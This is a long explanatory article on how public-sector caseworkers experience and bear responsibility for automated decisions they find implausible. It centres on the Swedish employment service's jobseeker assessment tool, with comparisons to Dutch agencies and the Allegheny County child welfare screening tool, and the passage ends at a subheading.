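# Civil servants' frustration and moral responsibility when automated systems make implausible decisions

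## Caseworkers and automated decisions in public agencies

Public agencies in many countries use automated decision systems, which are software that makes administrative decisions or recommends them to officials. These systems sort jobseekers, calculate benefits, and select taxpayers or families for further checks. Often a caseworker, a civil servant who handles individual cases, still meets the person concerned and delivers the result, which the caseworker sometimes thinks is plainly wrong.

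In 2021, an employment officer at the Swedish Public Employment Service told a researcher about using the agency's assessment tool, a statistical model that estimates a person's prospects of finding work. A jobseeker with a university education and relevant work experience could be classified as too far from the labour market to get the job support on offer. The officer could not see how the model had produced this result and would never have reached the same conclusion, but still had to tell the jobseeker. The officer called such results "completely insane".

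### Why caseworkers have discretion

The officer's complaint assumes that judging a jobseeker's situation is an officer's job. The standard account of that job is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His term covers schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion (the freedom to judge a case within the rules) over benefits and sanctions. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, and even a closely supervised housing clerk can affect who gets housing. Lipsky argued that these decisions and the routines behind them add up to the policy that the public actually receives.

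Lipsky thought that better rules could not fully replace discretion, because many situations were too complicated for programmed instructions and because the public wants officials to respond to the person in front of them as well as to be impartial. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion, either. Welfare regulations in the United States were so long, and changed so often, that staff could consistently follow only the most basic of them. Lipsky also argued that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. An official who loses discretion to software therefore also loses a source of self-regard and of standing with clients.

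Human discretion can also lead to unfair decisions. Heavy caseloads push workers into processing people in bulk, and at worst, in Lipsky's account, they give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Officials at the old Dutch student grants office knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. But Bovens and Zouridis (2002) recount in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that officials there also gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

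Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines and programmed formats. By then, the Dutch grants office had already handed much of its decision-making over to them.

### From the street to the screen

That office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store student records and print letters. But automating one step of a process requires standard inputs from the step before, so the office had to formalise more and more of the assessment. Bovens and Zouridis write that by the early 1980s its officers still formally assessed each application, but in practice could do little except press a button to accept or reject the decision the computer proposed.

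A law of 1986 then spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in students' forms replaced the officers. From then on a person judged an application only if the student lodged an objection. In the reorganisation that began around 1996, students started to enter their own data and the typists began to disappear as well. Bovens and Zouridis gave names to the stages:

| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
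|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for those who carry out the law |

Automated decisions still involve discretion. System designers and legal policy staff, most of whom never meet an applicant, decide how to define vague legal terms in code and which databases to link, and those choices then apply to every case.

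The Swedish officer works at the screen level, meeting citizens in person while a computer produces the answer. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that this intermediate stage, screen-level bureaucracy, may be the worst of the three arrangements for the rule of law. They cite a Dutch study by Groothuis and Svensson, published in 2000, in which most errors arose where an expert system gave only incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily.

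Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject with newer Dutch cases in *Automated Discretion*. Computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014, and they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submit each year. Officials handle the rest, such as a possible fraud or a birth abroad for which the agency has no digital data. Ministers and top managers keep formal authority, but much of the practical discretion has passed to software developers and the data analysts who search the records for patterns.

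Researchers disagree about how far automation removes caseworkers' discretion. Zouridis and colleagues limit the claim to large agencies that make routine decisions, and do not extend it to social work, schools or courts. They also report contrary findings. Inspectors who had to work with new enforcement software behaved strategically and protected their discretion, and a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that automation had concealed frontline discretion without removing it. An official who can no longer change a decision may still choose how to enter the facts.

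### Kinds of system, and who has the last word

Laws with an if/then structure are easy to turn into software, unlike laws that list interests for an official to weigh. Deciding whether a jobseeker needs support is much more like weighing interests than applying an if/then rule. This helps explain why agencies have come to use quite different kinds of system.

In a **fixed-rule system**, programmers write the legal conditions as instructions, and the same facts always give the same result. When a Dutch child turns six or twelve, for example, the software adjusts the parents' benefit. According to the KEHA Centre's *Instructions and support*, a Finnish employment authority automates decisions when the answer follows unambiguously from the law and the facts, or when the law leaves room for interpretation but the authority has long decided cases of that type in the same way. In Uppsala University's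 *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025), the informatics researcher Jenny Eriksson Lundström says such systems are attractive because everyone can see what is correct and which factors count. That is true of a well-maintained system, but in the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, even IT experts could not extract the decision rules from the software after decades of additions.

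In **statistical profiling**, a model learns from past cases which recorded features went along with long unemployment, then estimates the chance of it for each new jobseeker. The OECD's *Profiling tools for early identification of jobseekers who need extra support* (2018) contrasts this with rule-based profiling, which sorts people by criteria such as age or time out of work, and with profiling by a caseworker's judgement. The Flemish employment service used hundreds of variables, including jobseekers' clicks on its website, to estimate the probability of more than six months' unemployment. Austria's model sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances of returning to work. Any such model gives two people with the same recorded features the same estimate, however much they differ otherwise. Whether an official can follow the reasoning depends on the technique. Berman, de Fine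 Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, note that a small decision tree gives rules a person can read, while a neural network, the type of model in the Swedish tool, is usually a "black box".

A **risk score** is a number or flag showing the estimated chance of something bad, such as fraud or harm to a child. Agencies use it to choose whom to investigate. It can come from a statistical model or from rules written by hand. The Dutch tax authority used predefined fraud-risk rules to select returns for manual checking, and had announced that it would replace the rules with data analysis.

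Systems that use the same technique can differ in who makes the final decision. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* (Boos, 2024) classifies systems by what happens after the software produces its output. In a *suggesting* system, nothing happens until a person approves or overrides the output. In an *offloading* system, the output takes effect unless a person intervenes, and in a *superseding* system, no person takes part. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026), a review of the field, adopts this scheme and lists a further type, *preparing*, in which the software supplies information and people make all the decisions.

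Countries differ in how they use statistical profiling of jobseekers. In 2018, according to the OECD, profiling automatically determined the level of service or contact for jobseekers in Australia, Ireland and the United States, while Danish caseworkers used it voluntarily. Sweden has no fully automated AI-based decisions in the exercise of public authority, according to Uppsala University, but the employment service's profiling comes closest. Berman and colleagues report that caseworkers there are instructed to generally follow the recommendation but may override it in individual cases.

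Formally, the Swedish official makes the decision, and the tool's output is a suggestion. Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s also had the right to reject the computer's proposals. But officials can have a formal power to refuse and still have very little actual control. This matters for moral responsibility because people usually think that someone must have some control over a thing to be blamed for it.

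### What makes a decision implausible

An implausible decision is an output that a competent official who knows the case regards as clearly wrong. The definition depends on the official's judgement at the time, so an implausible decision may still prove accurate.

**Inaccurate predictions** become apparent later, once the outcome is known. Suppose a model rates a jobseeker as low-risk, the caseworker agrees, and the person is still out of work a year later. The prediction was wrong, though nobody had found it implausible. The OECD treats such errors as inevitable in any statistical model and adds that caseworkers make them too. A prediction that seems implausible can also turn out to be accurate. The Swedish graduate might in fact stay unemployed for a long time, and the model's prediction would then look better than the officer's. A single case is weak evidence either way, because the model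 estimates a probability.

A decision can be unlawful without looking strange. Designers of the Dutch student finance system coded the travel expense rules according to a reading of the law that an administrative court later rejected. A clerk looking at a single award might not have noticed anything wrong. Sometimes only the stated reasons are legally at fault. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings in the design*, Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman objected to a case system in which officers who deregister a jobseeker must pick one of eight preset justifications, with a free-text field for additions, because it saw a risk that the reasons would be misleading or inaccurate. The officer might still fully support the decision to deregister.

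Other decisions are **harsh but correct**. Since 1990, Dutch drivers caught by a speed camera have faced a fixed fine regardless of the circumstances. Previously, a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis reported in 2002 that the law no longer allowed this. An official may feel sorry for the driver, but the software has applied the law as it stands, so any objection is to what the legislature decided.

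These categories overlap, and an official's sense that a decision is absurd misses many errors and can also flag decisions that are correct. Tom Wills reported in *Sweden*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that a review of another system at the Swedish employment service, one that led to wrongly denied benefits, found that between 10% and 15% of the computer's decisions were probably incorrect. Staff had started to investigate because some expected letters were not going out. Software that paid men and women equally might have looked plainly wrong to a grants officer who believed that women students needed less money. The word "competent" in the definition is there to exclude such cases, but officials cannot always tell whether their own sense of absurdity is mistaken.

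### The evidence

Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical case studies from 2020 to 2025, of which 13 concern social welfare and public health and four the labour market. Six are from Sweden and four from the Netherlands. Only two, from Chile and China, are from outside the richer countries that the review groups as the Global North. Putri and Syahrina conclude that automation reduces discretion most in highly standardised fields such as employment services and least in policing, though the policing result rests on a single study. They searched only one database and included only open-access articles in English.

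Most research on how officials experience these systems consists of small interview studies. The Swedish officer was one of fifteen interviewees, about half of them managers and strategists, and a study of social assistance in two Swedish municipalities used seventeen interviews. Interviews are the best way to learn what officials think of a tool and why a result seems absurd to them, but they cannot establish how often such results occur or whether the official was right. For example, an interviewer could not verify the Swedish officer's claim never to have made mistakes of that kind.

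Some researchers do ethnography, spending weeks or months in an office watching people work. They can notice things that staff would not think to mention, or would not want to, such as an official entering facts selectively to get a particular answer. However, they observe only one or two offices.

To find out whether a system changes decisions, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without it. In a natural experiment, they use a comparison they did not arrange, for example when an agency introduces a tool in some regions before others, as the Swedish service did with a one-year pilot. However, the regions may differ in other ways. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which officials see a recommendation, but trials often use invented cases in which no real person loses a benefit. There are few studies of either kind, and they provide little information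 about what the officials were thinking.

Claims that software is more accurate than caseworkers need particular care, because the OECD found few studies comparing the two, and those had drawbacks in their design. Berman and colleagues add that an official working with a tool may perform differently from either one alone. A model that outperforms caseworkers in a direct comparison could therefore fail to improve an agency's decisions if officials override some of its correct recommendations and accept its mistaken ones.

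## How the Swedish jobseeker assessment tool decides and binds officials

The Swedish Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen) began using its assessment tool on 30 March 2020, together with a new programme, Prepare and Match. The programme offers up to a year of coaching, help with applications and similar support from an independent provider, usually a private company. It started in 32 municipalities and went national in 2021. Researchers at IFAU, a state institute that evaluates labour market policy, studied the first nine months. Their report, *Krom* (Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues, 2021), is named after the programme's original Swedish abbreviation. It combines the agency's records of every jobseeker registered in 2020 with interviews with 14 officials and 14 provider staff.

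The agency designed the programme for a middle group of jobseekers, those who could not find work unaided but did not first need more extensive help. The government had ordered a statistical tool to make assessments of jobseekers more uniform and accurate, so that money would go where it would do the most good. The tool is part of a case management system named Bär, and researchers sometimes call the tool Bär too.

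### From a jobseeker's record to a job chance

When someone registers, the system normally runs the tool before any official has looked at the case. It runs the tool again each time an official opens the file. The tool relies on a neural network, which in the 2020 version used about 30 pieces of information. Some concern the person, such as age, gender, education and earlier periods of unemployment. Others describe the person's postal area, including its levels of unemployment, income and education and the citizenship of its residents.

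The agency trained the network on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period. A profile is what the agency had on record about one jobseeker at one moment. From the patterns in these profiles, the network calculates probabilities for 14 possible future situations, and the tool adds two of them together:

**job chance = probability of a permanent job within 180 days + probability of a fixed-term or part-time job within 180 days**

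If the network gave a person a 15% probability of the first and 25% of the second, the job chance would be 40%. A part-time or temporary job therefore counts as much as a permanent one.

The agency had built the network to assess people when they registered, but in Prepare and Match officials also used it for people who had been registered for months or years. Time already spent out of work is one of the best predictors of whether a person will find a job, and the 2020 network did not account for the current spell of unemployment. Berman and colleagues compare this to estimating someone's risk of dementia without considering their age.

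### From a job chance to one of three outcomes

The agency made up for the omission outside the network. It set an upper and a lower limit for the job chance, and made both depend on how long the person had been registered. The tool compares the job chance with these limits and returns one of three results:

- **Too near the job market.** The job chance is above the upper limit. The agency expects the person to manage with digital services and a little help.
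- **Suitable for Prepare and Match.** The job chance is between the limits. Further limits within this range sort people into levels A, B and C, which determine how much the provider earns.
- **Too far away from the job market.** The job chance is below the lower limit. The agency is supposed to investigate further and offer more in-depth support of another kind.

Only the middle result counts as a "yes" to the programme. The limits are higher for people who have been registered longer. A chart published by the agency shows those in force from 26 May to 7 December 2020, under which a person with a job chance of 50% after 500 days got a "yes". Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that explain the decisions, gives the case of someone with a job chance of 40% after two weeks, who was too near. Berman and colleagues add two long-term unemployed people,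 both too far away:

| Job chance | Time registered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Two weeks | Too near |
| 50% | 500 days | Suitable |
| 45% | Long-term | Too far away, but close to the limit |
| 5% | Long-term | Too far away by a wide margin |

The person with a 45% chance is "too far away" from the job market, while the person with a 40% chance is "too near" it. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the 45% leaves out a long current spell of unemployment, which would lower a fuller estimate. To see this, a person needs to know how the network and the limits work together, which the agency did not explain to officials in any of the manuals that Berman and colleagues studied.

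The limits also control how many people enter the programme. Until 25 May 2020, nobody who had been registered for less than 90 days could start, whatever their chance of finding a job. The agency revised the limits on 26 May and again on 8 December. It had planned for an average of 6,500 participants a month in 2020 but had just under 3,000. According to Bennmarker and colleagues, one reason was that the limits made it easier for people with long registration periods to qualify, while officials, busy with the pandemic, were mostly dealing with newly registered jobseekers. More than 90% of the new registrants assessed with the tool were classed as too near. Among those assessed who were already registered at the launch, 37% got a "yes".

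The available money and the number of places thus help determine who is "too far away from the job market". *Too Far Away from the Job Market* points out that the phrase appears to describe only the jobseeker but also reflects the agency's needs.

### How a graduate can be "too far away"

An invented example shows how the tool can produce a result that an official finds absurd. An engineer aged 52 has a master's degree and twenty years' experience. She has been registered for 600 days and lives in a town with high unemployment. The network estimates her chance of getting a job at 44%. If the lower limit for someone registered that long is 47%, the result is "too far away". Two weeks after registering, she would have been "too near" with the same 44%, because under the 2020 limits even 40% was enough at that stage.

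The official who meets her sees a well-qualified woman who mainly needs introductions to employers, a service that providers offer. The Swedish officer who spoke of "completely insane" results did not say how long the graduates had been registered, so it is impossible to know whether their cases resembled hers. The same officer complained that people with hardly any education or work experience were assessed as too near. Such results would be unsurprising for new arrivals, since so many of them were put in that group.

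The engineer's result could also have come about, or changed, in several other ways.

**Missing facts.** The 2020 tool used only registered data about the jobseeker and the area, and nothing that she told the official about her needs, wishes or abilities. It could therefore miss a promising interview last week, or an illness that had kept her from applying. The data can also lack facts that the tool is designed to use. The tool has a code for disabilities that reduce working capacity, but the Swedish National Audit Office, Riksrevisionen, found that the agency takes a long time to identify such disabilities and misses many lasting ones. It concluded that digital and case-based ways of working had made the signs harder to notice.

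Leaving out jobseekers' own views may also deprive the tool of useful information. When the Danish employment service trained a model on both records and jobseekers' answers, the best predictor was how long people expected to be unemployed. The Swedish agency had reason to be cautious about such answers, because people could misstate their prospects to get the decision they wanted. Officials' impressions do not always help either. Berman and colleagues report that when the agency added officials' ratings of motivation and competence to a simpler model, its predictions did not improve.

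Even if the 44% is exactly right, it does not show whether a provider could help her. The network estimates the chance of a job, and the agency's limits turn that estimate into a judgement about support. Two people can have the same chance of a job although one needs only a few introductions and the other needs medical rehabilitation. An official's view that she needs the programme and the model's estimate of 44% are therefore about different things, and both may be right.

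If too few people were joining the programme, the agency could lower the limit from 47% to 43%. The engineer would then get a "yes" although nothing about her had changed. A jobseeker who got a "no" because the agency had raised a limit would not learn this from the decision, since the explanations did not mention limits.

**Chance.** The agency randomly assigned people in a band around each limit to one side or the other, to find out whether the programme worked. If the band around the lower limit reached down to 44%, the engineer might get a "yes" while someone with an identical record got a "no". Berman and colleagues accept that evaluating the programme is a serious reason for doing this, but they still count it as a departure from equal treatment.

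IFAU's *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (2024) evaluated the experiment by comparing people assigned to providers with similar people who got the agency's other support, near both the upper and lower limits. According to the summary in Arbetsförmedlingen's report to the government, *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026), the programme had no positive effect on earnings or lasting employment for either group, and it cost considerably more than the alternatives. A mistaken "no" near a limit therefore probably did less harm, on average, than the official feared. Some individuals might still have benefited from the programme, however, and the comparison provides little evidence about people whose chance of finding a job was far from any limit.

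**Sensitivity to small differences.** A small change in a neural network's input can sometimes change its output a lot. Two engineers with nearly identical records could get clearly different estimates of their job chances, and near a cutoff, even a small difference in the estimate would be enough to change the result. The agency refused to give Berman and colleagues access to the model, saying that people might manipulate their data or attack the system, so the researchers could not test how often this happens. The result can also change at the first meeting. If the jobseeker corrects some details, the official may have to run the tool again, and someone the agency called in because of a "yes" can leave with a "no".

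From the launch until 20 August 2020, the tool retrieved the wrong information about disabilities and region of birth for some jobseekers. For example, it treated people born abroad as born in Sweden. Most of those who entered the programme by mistake should have been assessed as too far from the labour market. The agency corrected the fault as soon as it discovered it, then reviewed the participants to move those at the wrong level. During those months, an official who thought a "yes" was plainly wrong could have been right because of an error nobody at the agency had noticed.

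The agency also created some contradictions by using two models. To fill places, it ran a similar but not identical model on people who were already registered, and sent offices lists of those who would probably get a "yes". Officials contacted them, ran the real tool and sometimes got a "no", which several found frustrating. An official could therefore face a contradiction between the two models' results without having formed their own view of the jobseeker.

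These causes call for different reactions. A data fault needs a correction, while a limit that depends on the budget is a policy that an official might dislike but could not call an error. Yet the official sees much the same thing on the screen in each case, a result and a list of factors.

### Why a "no" was harder to override than a "yes"

Officials using the agency's earlier profiling tool were supposed to consider its recommendation carefully and also use their professional judgement. Assadi's *En profilfråga* found that when the two conflicted, officials usually gave more weight to their own judgement.

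Prepare and Match came with stricter rules. For legal reasons, officials still made the formal decision, but Bennmarker and colleagues write that the agency always intended them to follow the tool's result in all but exceptional cases. An official's options in those cases depended on the result.

After a "yes", an official could decline to place the jobseeker in the programme. The rules listed nine reasons for cases where the person clearly could not take part, including pregnancy, certain disabilities and a course of study that was about to begin. Officials were not supposed to offer a place to jobseekers who reported that they would stop being unemployed within three months. Officials departed from a "yes" fairly often. The list did not include the official's belief that the estimate was wrong, but Bennmarker and colleagues describe the option to decline more broadly, as covering things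 the official notices that the tool has not taken into account, for example to do with health.

Accounts differ on what an official could do after a "no". According to one, there was no formal alternative to following it. According to Berman and colleagues, the official could ask a special working group within the agency to overrule the result. Bennmarker and colleagues help to reconcile the two accounts by writing that an official may not place someone in the programme *on their own* after a "no". An exception therefore had to come from the agency rather than from the official who had met the jobseeker. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* adds that some officials were reluctant to ask because the working group rarely agreed, so for them the option would have made little practical difference.

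The earlier description of the Swedish output as a suggestion therefore fits a "yes" much better than a "no". Nothing happened after a "yes" until an official acted on it, whereas a "no" stood unless the official persuaded somebody else to change it. The engineer's official could not have given her a place, however strong the arguments. The official would have had much more freedom if the tool had returned a "yes" and the programme had seemed unsuitable.

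The rules made sense if the main worry was that officials would admit too many people to a costly programme or favour some jobseekers, but they did less to protect people who were wrongly left out. After a "no", the official could still arrange other support, and a person who was "too far away" was supposed to get more of it. But the agency acknowledged that its recommendation could affect a person's chance of finding work.

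Jobseekers were free to turn down a place in the programme, but doing so could put their unemployment benefit at risk. If an official followed a mistaken "yes", a jobseeker might therefore have to choose between a provider who could do little for them and a possible loss of income.

### What officials saw and what they had to sign

With each result, the official saw a ranked list of the ten factors that had supposedly mattered most. The jobseeker's letter named only the top four. In an example that Berman and colleagues quote, these were unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time.

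The list did not show whether a factor had raised or lowered the estimate. It also left out the person's actual details, such as the number of months out of work. Suppose the jobseeker with a 40% job chance after two weeks is 50, and his age has lowered the estimate. His result is "too near", and the list may include his age. A reader would naturally think that being 50 had brought him nearer to a job, when it had actually lowered his estimated chance.

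The ranking was also unreliable. Unemployment duration always came first because the programmers had fixed it there, although the text told jobseekers that these were the main factors "in your case". For the long-term unemployed, the job chance probably affected the result more than a few extra months of unemployment did. The system ranked the other factors with a technique called LIME, which builds a much simpler model that roughly approximates the network for people similar to the jobseeker, then measures how much each factor contributes in that model. If the network gives a 20% job chance, LIME might calculate that age added 0.4% and education took away 0.3%. But the simpler model can misrepresent the network, and LIME can give different rankings for the same prediction.

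The official's screen showed neither the job chance nor how far it was from the nearest limit. Of the two long-term unemployed people in the table, the one with 5% is a clear case for the tool, and the one with 45% is almost a coin toss between "yes" and "no". An official would have had much better grounds for contesting the second result, but could not tell the two apart. Officials were also not told how accurate the tool was for different groups. Berman and colleagues suggest that one reason to hide the job chance is that a very low figure might discourage the jobseeker.

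The agency tried to help officials understand the results. An internal document explained, for example, that the model places people somewhat further from the job market if they have less education or live in a municipality with high unemployment. These are sensible rules of thumb, but a neural network combines its inputs, and their joint effect can differ from what each would suggest alone. An official who had learned that education brings people nearer to a job would probably find the engineer's result even stranger.

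The official then had to pass on the decision in a letter that the system produced by filling in a template with the result and the factors. The agency instructed officials not to change the text, which began, "By comparing your information with statistics, we have tried to assess" how near the person was to the job market. The letter carried the official's signature, and *Too Far Away from the Job Market* notes that a reader could easily assume that the official had the final say and had written the explanation. In fact, the official might have disagreed with the result and been unable to change it.

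Jobseekers who were refused a place got a written explanation only on request, so the official usually had to explain the decision in conversation. The standard text for refusals stated that the person was near to or far from the job market and would therefore not get a place. It did not state how near or far, or what would have changed the result. Jobseekers therefore had little basis for an objection, and the official could add little to the explanation.

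*Too Far Away from the Job Market* proposes a different text, which would mention the agency's current enrolment criteria and end with "I agree with this assessment". Officials would use it only when they agreed. This would not give anyone more power over the result, but it would stop the agency from presenting an official's signature as agreement when the official disagrees.

### What has changed since 2023

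Much of this has since changed. After several reviews found weaknesses in the first tool, the agency introduced a new model in April 2023, when the second version of Prepare and Match began. Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) describes it as a survival model, which estimates how long it takes for an event to happen, in this case for a person to find a job. The model now takes time registered into account, which deals with the main reason why 40% was too near and 45% too far away. The agency also designed it to estimate a person's chances without the effect of any labour market programmes they take part in.

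The agency reports that the new model performs well compared with the old one and with similar models in other countries, and that its estimates match the average outcomes for different groups, with a few small deviations. This is an improvement if it holds up in use, but it doesn't address some of the causes of implausible results. The model still estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding a job, not whether they would benefit from a provider. The agency has recognised this gap, and in 2023 it planned to spend the following three years developing models that would recommend particular kinds of support based on which has the best effect.

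The rule on overrides also changed. Under the agency's 2023 instructions, the tool's result is one part of the material for an overall assessment, and the official's assessment decides the outcome whether that result is "yes" or "no". On paper, the two results are now treated the same way. The official handling the engineer's case could now place her in the programme by giving reasons based on her situation and the labour market.

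The agency still depends on the tool to get the right mix of participants. It pays providers mainly for results, and they are supposed to use the income from people who find work sooner to cover the cost of those who need a lot of time. If officials admitted many people with very low job chances, that income might not cover the cost. Officials can therefore be formally free to depart from the tool and still have strong organisational reasons to follow it, and the written rule does not show which matters more in an ordinary office.

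The agency's information for jobseekers matches the new rule. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* describes the tool's recommendation as "one component" of a comprehensive assessment by the employment officer. It replaces the phrase "too far away" with a statement that the person needs in-depth support, which the agency will investigate further. An earlier version of the page listed 26 kinds of data. The current one lists 16, including registration date, education, experience in the occupations applied for, and country of birth. Knowledge of Swedish is not among the 16, although some officials had told Bennmarker and colleagues that poor Swedish was a major obstacle for some people who got a "yes" from the tool.

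The agency has also begun collecting some of the facts the tool lacks. Since spring 2022, it has offered a separate assessment to people who may have ill health or a disability. This assessment covers their abilities, the adjustments they need and the support that would suit them. By the end of August 2023, the agency had received 13,339 such cases and completed 8,504.

The main changes of 2025 concerned providers. Arbetsförmedlingen introduced ratings for them and cancelled 94 contracts in a review aimed at those with poor results. In its 2026 report to the government, the agency announces no new rules on overriding the tool, and it describes the original programme in milder terms than the researchers who studied it in 2020 did. It says that officials' final decisions in the first version rested on the tool's result and an overall assessment of whether the programme was right for the person,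 but it omits the rule that officials could not on their own place anyone in the programme after a "no".

Officials described absurd results in interviews from 2021, when that rule was still in force. Their complaints concern the old model and restrictions, and officials working today may have a different experience. The agency is due to deliver an evaluation of the second version by January 2027, but it will focus on how the programme affects jobseekers at different distances from the labour market.

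## What officials say about decisions they find absurd

The officer who called some of the tool's results "completely insane" was talking to the Swedish researcher Vanja Carlsson, whose article appeared in *Public Policy and Administration* in 2023. Carlsson conducted 15 interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, about half with managers or strategists and the rest with officials. Carlsson also read 16 documents, most of them written by the agency.

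Carlsson studied how people at the agency understood legal certainty, the principle that public decisions should be lawful, predictable and impartial. The questions covered how the agency had introduced the tool, how it differed from the old procedure, and whether it served equality, efficiency and legal certainty. The officials' complaints came up in their answers, although the study was not about frustration. Carlsson numbers the officials, so readers can see how many of them made each complaint.

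### What the Swedish officials said

Official 1 made the angriest complaint, about graduates whom "the robot" placed too far from the labour market. The official admitted to making mistakes like everyone else, but added, "I have never made that kind of mistake."

Much of the article's most striking testimony about the Swedish tool comes from this same official. Asked whether the tool's decisions were of good quality, Official 1 said they were not. The official also said that individual assessments were no longer allowed, and that "I'm more of an administrator today".

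The other officials were milder. Official 4 thought the tool sometimes produced "very strange assessments". Official 3 liked its speed, but said that age, gender and place of residence reveal nothing about what a jobseeker can do or needs. Official 2 said that the assessment was no longer based fully on needs, and that the system did not suit people with little schooling or limited Swedish, who needed someone to talk to. Official 5 described fairly clear instructions to keep personal interpretation to a minimum.

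Some managers saw the same features as strengths. One thought the assessment was better because jobseekers had no part in it, since a good assessment should use data the agency already has and not what people say when asked. Another imagined an official with a giant chart and a spreadsheet spending weeks on a calculation that the machine does at once. But officials had been trying to work out what support a person needed, taking into account the person's hopes as well as education and experience, which is a different task from that calculation.

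Other interviews suggest that Official 1's complaint was common, although the tone was unusual. Carlsson reports that all the officials whom Bennmarker and colleagues interviewed for IFAU said the tool's decisions often conflicted with their professional judgement. Berman and colleagues also found mostly negative reactions in Sweden, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI. The review attributes these reactions to a lack of transparency, results that were hard to interpret, limited knowledge of AI and poor involvement of the people concerned. However, Carlsson co-wrote the Berman study, so it is not a fully independent check.

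### Why officials still called the tool fair

Most of the officials who criticised the results still believed that the tool made decisions more legally certain. Official 4 mentioned the strange assessments and then, when asked about the tool's benefits, said that it helped the agency treat people more equally because everyone got the same kind of assessment. Official 2 compared it to a square template that gives every jobseeker the same process, whichever official they meet.

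These views are compatible. Before 2020, two jobseekers with identical records could have got different answers because one met a generous official and the other a strict one. With the tool they get the same answer, which removes one kind of unfairness even if the answer suits neither of them. The agency had reason to worry about this kind of unfairness, since official reports had found that women received less support than men.

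Official 5 was the only interviewee who understood legal certainty differently, saying that a decision is legally certain only if the agency can take account of a person's specific problems or complex situation. Carlsson's analysis gives this view legal support, because the agency's rules require it to adapt its work to each jobseeker and draw up an individual action plan with them. An agency that uses the same procedure for everyone but gives some people the wrong support may therefore be failing to carry out the law.

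Uniform treatment can also make discrimination harder to recognise. Carlsson asked one manager whether a tool built on officials' earlier decisions would reduce the risk of discrimination. The manager thought it would, but added with a laugh that if the agency did build in something discriminatory, "at least it affects everyone". That is a poor defence, because a model that marks down people born abroad may treat all of them alike and still treat them worse than people born in Sweden.

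The officials may have picked up some of this language from their employer, whose reports had justified the tool by saying it increased legal certainty. But they were probably not just repeating what their employer said, since they were willing to tell a researcher that the results were strange. They seem to have seen a real benefit in consistency, and although they were frustrated, they did not reject automation itself.

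### Where the frustration comes from

Carlsson attributes the officials' frustration to the combination of seeing the tool make decisions they thought wrong and having little freedom to do anything about it. Three other conditions could each add to the frustration: having to deliver such a decision in person, being unable to explain it, and losing professional standing. The Swedish officials faced all five conditions at once, so it helps to look at offices where only some were present.

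*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be placed in care. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and the supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the agency investigates unless the supervisor goes through an override procedure.

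#### Seeing the error

Officials in both places noticed results that looked wrong because they knew things that the model did not take into account. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because it included the child's father, but the screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. A supervisor said that a wrong score is easy to spot when the only complaint is that a teenager has been skipping school, because a high score must then come from other records about the family. One screener has a niece with three children by three different fathers, and considers her a good mother. The screener was sure that any report about the niece would get a high score, and thought this unfair.

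It is well established that officials see a conflict between the output and the case in front of them, but less clear that the output is wrong. The Allegheny tool predicts what may happen over two years, whereas the screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now. A teenager who skips school could be in no immediate danger and still be likely to enter care later. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that predicting so far ahead was not their job, while others thought the longer view complemented their own. In Sweden, too, the prediction and the official's judgement were about different things.

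#### Lacking the power to correct it

Official 5's remark about instructions and Official 1's complaint about individual assessments both describe a lack of power, which is consistent with the rule that officials could not place anyone in the programme after a "no". But officials who have the formal power to disagree can feel similarly powerless.

Supervisors in Allegheny County could override even the highest scores, but some supervisors and screeners said they sometimes went along with a score against their own best judgement. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk scores. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, but workers felt they had crossed an unspoken line in some months. One supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

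Staff could also send comments about scores that seemed mistaken. Some got no reply, and others got an explanation of why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said, and several had given up. These workers had some power over individual cases but almost none over the system, so they could expect the same problem to recur. Kawakami and colleagues removed even the participants' code numbers from the most sensitive quotations, which protects the workers but makes it hard to tell how many of the thirteen felt this pressure.

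*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) links workers' frustration to pressure to use algorithms meant to standardise their decisions. However, researchers had asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs in only one of the studies reviewed.

#### Delivering the decision in person

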